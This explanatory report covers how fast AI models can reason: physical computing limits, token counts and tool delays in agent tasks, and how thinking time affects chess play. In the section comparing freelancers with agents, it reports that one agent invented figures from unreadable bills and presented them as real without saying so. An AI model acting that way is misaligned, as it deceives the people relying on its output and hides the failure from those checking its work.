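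At the minimum of 12 microseconds per token, the machine would write about 62,000 words per second. That is about 62,000 times faster than someone who types one word per second, or about a sixteenth of the millionfold speed-up in the old prediction. Reaching a millionfold would take a model with far fewer sequential steps, or one that wrote many tokens per pass.

### How delay grows with model size

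The estimate above depends on the design of today's models. A result published by Fisher in 1988, which Markov considers one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing, holds for any design. Suppose a computation runs for *t* steps on a machine whose parts can signal only to parts nearby. In a flat machine, the answer can depend on about *t*² parts, because signals from more distant ones arrive too late. Each part can do at most *t* operations, so the total is at most about *t*³. In a three-dimensional machine it is *t*⁴. A computation of *T* operations therefore needs at least about

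T^⅓ steps in a flat machine, or T^¼ steps in a three-dimensional one.

The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't give a speed in tokens per second, but it shows how speed must fall as models grow. If a model becomes a thousand times as large and uses all its weights for every token, it needs at least 10 times as many steps in a flat machine and at least 5.6 times as many in a three-dimensional one. Erdil's square-root rule for existing hardware implies that the same growth would make a model about 32 times slower. Better machines could reduce this slowdown but not eliminate it.

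### Ten ways to cut the delay

Nobody has to wait for faster circuits to reduce the time for a whole task. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, starts from a programming task that a 70-billion-weight Llama model finished in 1,500 milliseconds on Cerebras hardware, at 1,500 tokens per second. He lists ten ways to make such a task faster:

| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
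| Programming languages that need fewer tokens | The task |
| Stopping early on easy steps, or running several short chains of reasoning and keeping the best | How the model runs |
| Shorter chains of reasoning | The model |
| Training the model to do its reasoning in a few forward passes, without writing it out | The model |
| Fewer bits per weight, fewer weights, or several layers merged into one wide layer | The model |
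| Higher clock rates with stronger cooling | The hardware |
| Chips that are more specialised than Cerebras's | The hardware |
| Weights built into the chip | The hardware |
| Retraining the model into a single tangle of logic gates with no separate layers | Both |
| Different technology, such as computing with light | The hardware |

Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the ten routes together cut the task's time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. He presents this as a guess and doesn't estimate how much each route would contribute.

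If the Llama model spent the whole 1,500 milliseconds writing, it wrote 2,250 tokens. At the dedicated-circuit estimate of 83,000 tokens per second, these would take 27 milliseconds. To meet the guess of 10 milliseconds, the program and any reasoning would have to fit into about 830 tokens. This looks possible in principle, but it needs both a machine running at the estimated maximum speed and a model that writes about a third as much. At the HC1's speed, only 170 tokens would fit into 10 milliseconds.

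Changing a model to make it faster could also make it less capable. Gwern suggests running ten copies of a small, fast model and picking the best answer, which he thinks could match a model ten times as large. This works best when answers are easy to check, as they often are for programs that come with tests.

His most extreme design runs at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant and would burn up at once if the cooling failed. At that rate a tick lasts 10 picoseconds, in which light covers 3 millimetres and a signal in Chang's wire covers 0.7. Even if the voltage stayed the same, a chip like Jalapeño would need about 41 kilowatts. (Gwern also describes transistors that switch in nanoseconds, which would be about a hundred times too slow for such a clock.)

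Gwern makes 10 milliseconds seem less outlandish by pointing out that a virtual-reality headset renders a new frame in about that time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a headset can compute most pixels in parallel, whereas much of a program has to be produced in order. Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds, except perhaps to beat a rival. In financial trading, for example, a nanosecond's advantage can decide who gets the trade.

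### Landauer's bound

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The heat has to appear because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. The erased information therefore ends up in the random movement of molecules.

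Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but it would also limit speed if a chip could get rid of only so much heat. The Jalapeño chip performs up to 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. That is 18 million times Landauer's bound. Even if each operation erased a hundred bits, the chip would still use about 180,000 times the minimum energy.

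In principle, computers can avoid Landauer's minimum. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that it applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because its input can be recovered from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of such reversible operations. Markov reports that superconducting circuits at 4 degrees above absolute zero have used less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they apparently don't scale to large sizes. Reversible logic would also do little for ordinary chips, which lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and repeaters.

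### Quantum limits and the "ultimate laptop"

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs at least

t = h / 4E

to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

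The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap *S* between the state at the start and at time *t* has a real part and an imaginary part, and both must be zero before the two states are fully distinguishable. Using the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*), Margolus and Levitin show that

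Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When both parts of *S* are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so *t* must be at least *h*/(4*E*). A system that runs through a long series of different states, as a computer does, needs at least twice that minimum time per step. That allows at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule.

Chips are far from the Margolus-Levitin limit. One tick at 1.7 gigahertz requires only 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, while Jalapeño uses nearly 200 billion times as much for each arithmetic operation. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) works out which systems can reach the limit exactly. A system cannot reach it if it has some chance of being in every one of its possible states, and thermal noise tends to put systems in that condition.

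Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary computer of one kilogram and one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass became energy available for computing, it would have *E* = *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and could perform at most

4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Jalapeño reaches about 10¹⁶. Most of the energy in an ordinary chip is locked up in the mass of its atoms, and the chip uses huge numbers of electrons to store each bit.

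Releasing that energy would turn the laptop into something like a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to control matter in that state. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, which would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun, even if only one in ten billion operations failed. Lloyd puts the limit for ordinary matter at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each bit, still about 600,000 times Jalapeño's clock rate.

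The 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations are also mostly parallel. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's 10 centimetres, so if each step in a chain needs a signal from the far side, the chain can run at only about 3 billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of a desktop processor today. Faster chains would have to stay within a smaller space. According to Lloyd, computation becomes fully serial only if the kilogram of matter is compressed into a black hole, which would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

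## Tokens needed per task and the speed-up on whole tasks

A model that writes ten times faster than a person doesn't necessarily finish a task ten times sooner. It may need far more words than the person would, and it may have to wait for other programs. The speed-up on a whole task is

task speed-up = human time ÷ (tokens used ÷ tokens per second + tool time),

where tool time is how long the model waits for the programs it calls, such as a search engine or a set of software tests.

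Suppose an expert needs an hour for a task and a model needs 200,000 tokens. At 70 tokens per second, the model takes 48 minutes, so it is 1.3 times as fast as the expert. At 750 tokens per second, the top speed of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, it takes 4.4 minutes and is 13.5 times as fast. Adding five minutes of tool time would cut the speed-up from 13.5 to 6.4 times at the higher speed, but only from 1.3 to 1.1 times at the lower speed.

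At 70 tokens per second, a model writes 252,000 tokens in an hour. If the task takes more than that, the expert finishes first.

### How many tokens a task takes

AI agents work through a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Recent tests mostly report between 6,000 and 225,000 output tokens per task. The number depends as much on the model as on the task. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program the logic of video games, Claude Opus 5 wrote 74,000 tokens per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote between 6,500 and 13,700, depending on the software that connected it to its tools.

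*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long professional computer-use tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of them with 37,000 tokens per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.5% with about 225,000. The table adds results from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), in which agents resolve software issues from start to finish, and *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which consists of scientific workflows.

| Test | Model | Output tokens per task | Writing time at 70 per second | Writing time at 750 per second |
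|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Cycle* | GPT-5.4 | 6,000 (median) | 1.4 min | 8 s |
| *SWE-Cycle* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11,000 (median) | 2.6 min | 15 s |
| *FrontierChallenge* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 23,100 | 5.5 min | 31 s |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5 | 37,000 | 8.8 min | 49 s |
| *GameLogicBench* | Claude Opus 5 | 74,000 | 18 min | 1.6 min |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 225,000 | 54 min | 5 min |

These counts include failed attempts, and on the harder tests most attempts fail. The 200,000 tokens in the example are therefore at the high end of what agents use today, although longer projects can take more. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extended their own code over 5 to 15 steps and spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step. At GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens per second, that is enough for about 120,000 tokens.

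Generating tokens is often only a small part of the time a model spends on a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 11.7 minutes to complete a software issue, an average of about 16 tokens per second over the whole run. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 22.8 minutes on the scientific workflows, but at its standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, it could have generated its 23,100 tokens in about 7 minutes.

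Some reports give much larger token counts because they also include input. Each time an agent calls the model, it resends the whole history of the task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 software issues, four times each, and found that this repeated input made up most of the tokens.

Repeated input adds to the bill but takes little time. GPT-5.6 Sol used 6.3 million input tokens per scientific workflow, but 98.8% of them were cached, leaving about 76,000 new tokens to process. By Epoch AI's timings, Sol can process 100,000 input tokens in about two seconds, so it spends nearly all its working time generating its 23,100 output tokens.

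The number of tokens also varies from one run to the next. Bai and colleagues found that, among four runs on the same problem, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. If a second run of the one-hour task took 400,000 tokens instead of 200,000, the model at 70 tokens per second would need 95 minutes, which is longer than the expert would take.

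The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will need. Experts had estimated how long each of the 500 issues would take a developer, and these estimates correlated only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the issues rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated over an hour. A model can therefore be much faster than a person on one task and slower on another that looks equally hard.

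### One long chain or a thousand short ones

The formula should include only tokens that must come one after another. The best-known example is the December 2024 ARC-AGI-1 test of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, using 33.5 million tokens, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 5.7 billion. These token counts are totals for all 100 puzzles, though forum posts sometimes quote them as figures per puzzle. The price ARC Prize lists for the whole set confirms this, since $2,680 is the cost of 33.5 million tokens at $80 per million.

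| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens for 100 puzzles | Tokens per puzzle | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 335,000 | 56,000 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 57 million | 56,000 |

At 70 tokens per second, a single chain of 57 million tokens would take more than nine days, but an average attempt of 56,000 tokens takes 13 minutes, and separate attempts can run at the same time. ARC Prize lists 13.8 minutes per puzzle for the larger run, which fits about 67 tokens per second with all 1,024 attempts running in parallel.

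ARC Prize lists 1.3 minutes for the smaller run, but it probably ran several puzzles at once and divided the total time by the number of puzzles. If a single puzzle had taken 1.3 minutes, each attempt would have had to generate more than 700 tokens per second, which is implausible for a large model in 2024.

### Shorter reasoning

Using half as many tokens saves as much writing time as doubling the token speed. Models could often use fewer tokens. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), GLM-5.2 wrote 22,000 tokens per coding task and GPT-5.5 wrote 8,700, with the same software around them. GLM-5.2 scored only 0.43 points higher. At equal token speeds, GPT-5.5 would finish writing about 2.5 times as fast.

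Reasoning text is wordy partly because each extra token gives the model another forward pass of computation. Training that rewards correct answers regardless of length adds to this, because it doesn't penalize repetition or unnecessary checks. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version of o3 consistently used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers.

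Developers can discourage this with a length penalty during training:

reward = 1 for a correct answer − penalty × tokens used

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. A correct answer earns 0.9 if it takes 10,000 tokens and 0.7 if it takes 30,000, so the model learns to leave out steps it doesn't need. But the penalty can also make it stop too early. If the model gets 60% of problems right with 5,000 tokens and 80% with 30,000, the short answers earn 0.55 on average and the long ones 0.50, so training would favour the short answers even though fewer of them are correct.

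A model can also save tokens by writing notes instead of sentences. "The train travels for 3 hours at 80 kilometres per hour, so the distance it covers is 3 times 80, which is 240 kilometres" takes about 32 tokens, while "3 × 80 = 240" contains the same calculation in about six. A person can still check the arithmetic, but has to work out what the numbers refer to, which gets harder as the notes get longer. Gwern, who considers written reasoning highly wasteful, also suggests cutting unnecessary branches of reasoning and using larger vocabularies, in which each token covers more text.

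The most radical option is to reason without words. A forward pass ends with a long list of numbers, called a vector, which the model normally uses to choose one token. The model could instead feed the vector into the next pass. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, while the vector in Llama 405B has 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 262,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but passing on the vector still preserves far more information than passing on one token.

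A model that reasons in vectors still has to run its passes in sequence, so it saves time only if it needs fewer of them, as in Gwern's proposal. People also can't read the vectors, so they can't look through them for the step where an argument went wrong, as they can with 9,000 reasoning tokens.

Cutting the text that tools return can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of this text raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent used extra rounds to work out what was missing and read it again.

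### Waiting for tools

An agent usually can't continue until its tool returns a result. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, describe the time for a whole run as the sum, over all rounds, of

model time + time of the slowest tool call in that round.

Tool calls in the same round can run side by side, but fewer than 10% of the rounds they examined contained more than one.

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job:

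overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. However large *s* gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Sol Ultrafast writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier, but Er reports that it completed GDPval, a test of professional tasks such as preparing documents, only 5.6 times as fast. With *s* = 14 and an overall speed-up of 5.6, the formula gives *p* = 0.88. Writing would then have taken 88% of the original time, so even instant writing would make these tasks only 8.7 times as fast.

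However, the two figures may not have the same baseline. OpenAI's factor of 14 is a maximum, while Er's 5.6 comes from a test that Cerebras ran in Codex, and Cerebras didn't state which tier the ordinary Sol used. If Ultrafast was only 10 times as fast as the ordinary version in that test, everything else took about 9% of the time. So 12% is an upper estimate, as long as both versions wrote about the same number of tokens.

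Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Er reports that Sol Ultrafast writes 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it was only 7 times as fast on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, taking 11 hours and 11 minutes to Fable's 78 hours and 27 minutes. If the questions ran one after another, Sol averaged 16 seconds per question, enough for 12,000 tokens at most, and Fable averaged 113 seconds, enough for about 7,700 tokens at its lower speed. Sol may have lost part of its speed advantage by writing more tokens per question.

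Coding agents spend a larger share of their time on tools because they compile programs and run tests. Yu and colleagues measured this share on software issues (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and coding projects that can take hours (SWE-Marathon). The table applies Amdahl's law to their results, assuming everything outside the tools speeds up equally.

| Tasks | Share of time in tools | Overall speed-up if the model is 14 times faster | Limit with an instant model |
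|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon, lowest share | 3.6% | 9.5 | 28 |
| SWE-Marathon, median | 12% | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Marathon, highest share | 74% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

These shares come from a 27-billion-weight model on the researchers' own hardware and would differ for other systems, but other studies find similar shares. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average of 39% across three coding benchmarks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13 to 48%. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), work outside the language model took up most of the time in five of the ten applications tested.

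Starting up an agent can take longer than running its tools. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's reasoning took 40 to 45% of the time for a coding task, and preparing the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48%. An infinitely fast model would have completed those tasks at most 1.8 times as fast. An operator could avoid much of the startup delay by preparing workspaces in advance.

Some tool time is probably spent waiting for people. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls from real use of Codex. The calls took 418 hours in total, and for about 78 of those hours the tools themselves were not running. This extra delay was usually only 0.13 seconds per call, but it was 10 seconds or more for 1% of calls. The researchers suspect that some commands had to wait for approval.

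Yu and colleagues reduced the time agents spend waiting for tools with a method similar to speculative decoding. While one tool is running, a small model guesses the next tool call and starts it in an isolated copy of the workspace. The system keeps the result only if the main model makes the same call and none of the files involved has changed. About 42% of the guesses met both conditions, which made the agent 1.31 times as fast on SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times as fast on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gains were largest on tasks with long tool runs, where a faster model helps least.

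### People and agents on the same tasks

Few studies have timed people and agents on the same work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three hired freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using any software they liked. Four agent set-ups also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

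On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower, so the time comparison mainly covers tasks that suited agents, especially those they could solve by writing a program. The study is also small, and its models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

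Some failures looked like successes. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. An employer who didn't check the numbers would have recorded the task as completed very quickly.

If a person has to redo every failed task, the average time is

agent time + (1 − success rate) × human time.

An agent that works 8.5 times as fast as a person needs 12% of the human time. If it succeeds on 50% of tasks and a person redoes the rest, the total is 62% of the human time, so the speed-up falls to 1.6. With a success rate of 90%, the speed-up is 4.6. These figures assume that failures are obvious. If someone has to check every result, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the speed-up at 90% falls to 2.4. Faster writing by the agent can't raise it above 3.3, because checking and redoing still take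 30% of the human time.

The freelancers' own use of AI also suggests that checking takes a lot of time. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to review and debug the results. The slower group may also have been less skilled to begin with, since the freelancers chose how to use AI.

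Dividing the work by step went better in one trial. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

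## Thinking time and decision quality in chess

More thinking time improves the play of both people and chess programs, but the gain shrinks as play approaches perfection. Doubling the time has typically added 50 to 100 rating points for programs and probably adds less than 50 for grandmasters. Chess is the best-measured case because clocks control how long each side thinks and strong programs can grade every move. People and programs also played each other for decades, which put them on one rating scale.

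### The Elo scale

The Elo system gives every player a number. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 60-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.15)), or 58.5%. If half the games are draws, that means about 33 or 34 wins and 16 or 17 losses in 100 games. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%.

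Only the differences between chess ratings are meaningful, and they are reliable only among players who play each other often enough. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it is now virtually impossible to rate Stockfish, the leading engine, on the human scale, because people can't get enough draws or wins against it. Engines now have their own rating lists. CCRL's *Blitz Rating List* (2026) puts Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792, but that doesn't mean it is exactly 992 points better than a person rated 2,800.

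### What engines gain from more time

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson began using his chess machine Belle to measure how thinking time affects play. He had it play 20-game matches against an identical copy that searched one ply (one move by one side) deeper. The computer-chess researcher Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed would add 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as long, or about 2.5 doublings, it should add about 250 rating points, enough for the deeper-searching copy to score 16 out of 20. This prediction held for searches of four to six plies, but at greater depths Belle's rating grew more slowly.

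Later estimates are lower. A contributor to the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth* estimated that doubling the thinking time added around 70 points and predicted that this would fall to 50 by 2017. In another thread, *Computer Chess Strength*, a contributor estimated about 50 points per ply, but noted that modern engines skip most possible moves and often need less than twice the time to search an extra ply. By that estimate, doubling the time would be worth somewhat more than 50 points. These estimates come from experienced hobbyists and depend on the engine and on how long it already thinks. *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* describes the same decline when Stockfish plays against itself.

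Draws explain much of the decline. If an engine never loses to a copy of itself with half the thinking time, but 90% of their games are draws, it scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. The table shows the leads for other draw rates.

| Share of games drawn | Highest possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 80% | 60% | 70 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
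| 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 points |

In the thread *Doubling of time control*, contributors fitted a curve to games that the engine Komodo played against itself. They extrapolated that doubling the thinking time would add nothing once Komodo reached about 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL's rating scale, because every game would be a draw. One participant objected that the data meant little without information about the opponents and openings.

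*Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, includes tests that start from positions in which one side is already about a pawn ahead. These positions produce fewer draws, so they reveal improvements that would hardly show in games from the normal starting position.

### Training and search in Hex

An engine can also play better because it has learned more. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far learning can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to try to connect their own sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Every version played 1,024 games against each of the others.

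In the range where more training helped, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. That is about 150 points per doubling, which gives a player with twice the training computation of its opponent an expected score of 70%. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and compares it with a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. In this game, a tenfold increase in computation adds exactly 400 Elo points, fairly close to the 500 he measured, though he says the match may be a coincidence.

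Jones then varied how many positions the program searched per move on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512. He found that a program could match one with ten times as much training by thinking longer, but it needed about 15 times as much computation per move. If ten times the training is worth 500 points, so is 15 times the search, which makes each doubling of search worth about 128 points.

The curve flattened at both ends. With very little search, a bit more barely helped, and near perfect play there was little left to gain. Hex can't end in a draw, so draws don't explain the flattening near perfect play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted the results for one of Jones's networks and could predict its performance with larger searches from its performance with smaller ones. Training always used 64 positions per move, so the network's gains in that test came entirely from searching more during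 play.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

### Grandmasters with less time

The best-known study of human players is by Chabris and Hearst (2003), who used an engine to count the blunders of the same 23 grandmasters in hundreds of slow and rapid games (Chabris, *Selected Publications*). Gobet gives the details in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. The slow games allowed about three minutes per move and the rapid games less than 30 seconds. A blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones, an increase of 36.5%.

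Chabris and Hearst called this loss of quality "definite and substantial". Gobet disagreed, arguing that cutting the time to a sixth should have done more damage if grandmasters' strength came mainly from calculating ahead. He took the result as evidence that they mostly recognise good moves from patterns they have learned. He also pointed out that nobody had counted weaker players' blunders for comparison, and that the engine detected only gross mistakes, whereas top players often lose through many small ones.

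These figures can be roughly converted into Elo. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) gives an average of 49 moves for the rapid games, so 1.83 extra blunders per 1,000 moves is one extra blunder per player every 11 games. If each one turned a draw into a loss against an equal opponent who still had the full time, the hurried player's score would fall from 50% to 45.5%, a drop of about 31 Elo points. If each turned a win into a loss, the drop would be 63 points. Going from three minutes to 30 seconds halves the time about 2.6 times, so the drop is 12 to 24 points per halving, not counting smaller mistakes.

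Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against four to eight strong players give another estimate, which includes mistakes of every size. Kasparov divided his time among all the boards, while each opponent played only one. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's strength was only slightly lower under these conditions. Gobet's updated median for Kasparov's performance in these matches is 2,682. His official rating rose from about 2,700 in the mid-1980s to about 2,850 in 1999, so playing simultaneously probably lowered his performance by around 100 points. He had a quarter to an eighth of the time per game, which works out to 33 to 50 points for each halving of thinking time. This estimate is rough because his results varied widely from match to match.

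People may also get better at playing fast. Jeremic and colleagues analyzed the same rapid games with a newer engine, Rybka 3, and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves, more than the older engine had detected. The rate was 5.84 in rapid games from 2002 to 2007. They suggest that players had adapted after most tournaments shortened their time limits in 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, which they attribute to a general rise in ratings.

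### Blitz ratings and first choices

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined three samples of blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Although players had less than 5% of the normal time, their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

The correlation between slow and fast performance shows that the best slow players are mostly also the best fast players, but not that they play as well in five minutes as in two hours. If everyone played 300 points worse in blitz, the order of the players and the correlation would stay the same. Burns also found that blitz narrows the differences between players, though less so among stronger ones, and concluded that search is undoubtedly important.

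Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, tested whether thinking longer helps by comparing each player's first idea with the same player's final choice. They used chess problems that had a clear best move and graded both choices with an engine. Experts and weaker players both improved significantly by thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

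Neuroscience News, however, describes a study in which longer thought went with worse moves among professional players facing positions of equal objective difficulty. This doesn't necessarily mean that thinking longer made the moves worse, because players choose how long to think, and they think longest when they don't know what to do. The study similarly explains a long think as a reflection of how hard the position seems to the player. Moxley and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two choices by the same person in the same position.

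### A thousandfold speed-up

Ten doublings multiply thinking time by 1,024. If each doubling added the same number of points, the results would be dramatic:

| Gain per doubling | Gain after ten doublings | Expected score against the original player |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points (a rough human figure) | 350 | 88% |
| 50 points | 500 | 95% |
| 70 points | 700 | 98% |
| 100 points (Newborn's early figure) | 1,000 | 99.7% |

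A strong engine can't keep gaining the same amount from each doubling of thinking time. A score of 95% requires winning at least 90% of the games, and two copies of a modern engine draw far too often for that. A weak engine has more room to improve, so its first few doublings might come close to the gains in the table.

The human row extrapolates far beyond what these studies measured. Grandmasters lost relatively little when their time fell from three minutes per move to 30 seconds, but nobody in the studies had 50 hours per move, which is a thousand times three minutes. A reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that people would use that much time unusually well, because they concentrate on the most important lines of play. According to this reader, engines before 1997 did best against people in fast games and fell behind when both sides had more time. People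 may therefore gain more from each doubling of thinking time at long time limits than at short ones.

### Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, but it needed a supercomputer with special chess chips to calculate fast enough. Ege Erdil used the match as an example of machines reaching human-level skill before they could match human speed. By his account, engines on ordinary computers were then rated only 2,400 to 2,500 and would have needed orders of magnitude more time to play as well as the best humans.

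The gains per doubling of thinking time allow a rough check. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, so an ordinary computer had to make up 300 to 400 points. At 100 points per doubling, a 300-point gap takes three doublings, or eight times as long. At 50 points per doubling, a 400-point gap takes eight doublings, or 256 times as long. If Kasparov kept to three minutes per move, the computer would have needed between 24 minutes and about 13 hours per move to match him.

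Even that may be optimistic. Another reader objected that an ordinary computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and that extra thinking time stops helping once the memory is full.

The slow period didn't last long. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the engine Shredder 9 above human level by 2005, on an ordinary 1,200-megahertz processor. Higher clock speeds explain only part of the gain. In 1984, the leading program ran at 4 megahertz and had a rating of 1,631, nearly 1,200 points below the best human players. A clock 300 times as fast amounts to about eight doublings. At 50 to 100 points per doubling, that adds 400 to 800 points. The rest came from better programs and from chips that did more per clock cycle.

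### Where chess is easier than research

A chess engine can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move without playing it. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to run the reaction to learn the result, unless she has an equally reliable simulation. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, so a program never has to decide which problem is worth solving.

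A chess program also doesn't need new concepts. The pieces and legal moves are given, and it can find a strong move without inventing a theory to explain it. A scientist may gain little from more time until she finds the right concept. Jones had wondered whether his Hex programs would suddenly improve when they found a key insight, but their play improved smoothly as computation increased. He warned that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

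Even in chess, extra thinking time is a poor substitute for knowledge. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose work Gobet summarises, remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, 180 times as long.

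## Whether more or faster reasoning solves harder problems

Faster reasoning lets a model reach sooner the answers it could reach anyway. Longer reasoning can also let it solve problems it otherwise couldn't, because some problems take more dependent steps than a short chain of thought contains. Good evidence supports both effects, but the gains from longer reasoning tend to shrink. In a 2026 test, repeated long attempts achieved nothing on most of the hardest problems.

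A faster model can do more reasoning before a deadline. In an hour, GPT-6 Astra can write 162,000 tokens at its usual 45 per second, while a model that runs at 750 per second can write 2.7 million. If the limit is a number of tokens or a sum of money instead of time, the faster model only finishes sooner, whether or not it succeeds.

### What written reasoning adds

A forward pass runs through the same number of layers for every question. In one pass, a model with 100 layers does as much sequential work to add 2 and 2 as it does on a question that takes a thousand dependent steps. Wider layers let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps.

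Writing out its reasoning helps a model solve harder problems because it allows a longer chain of computation. While a model processes a token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next pass then reads. A model with 100 layers that writes 9,000 reasoning tokens can therefore run up to 900,000 layers in sequence.

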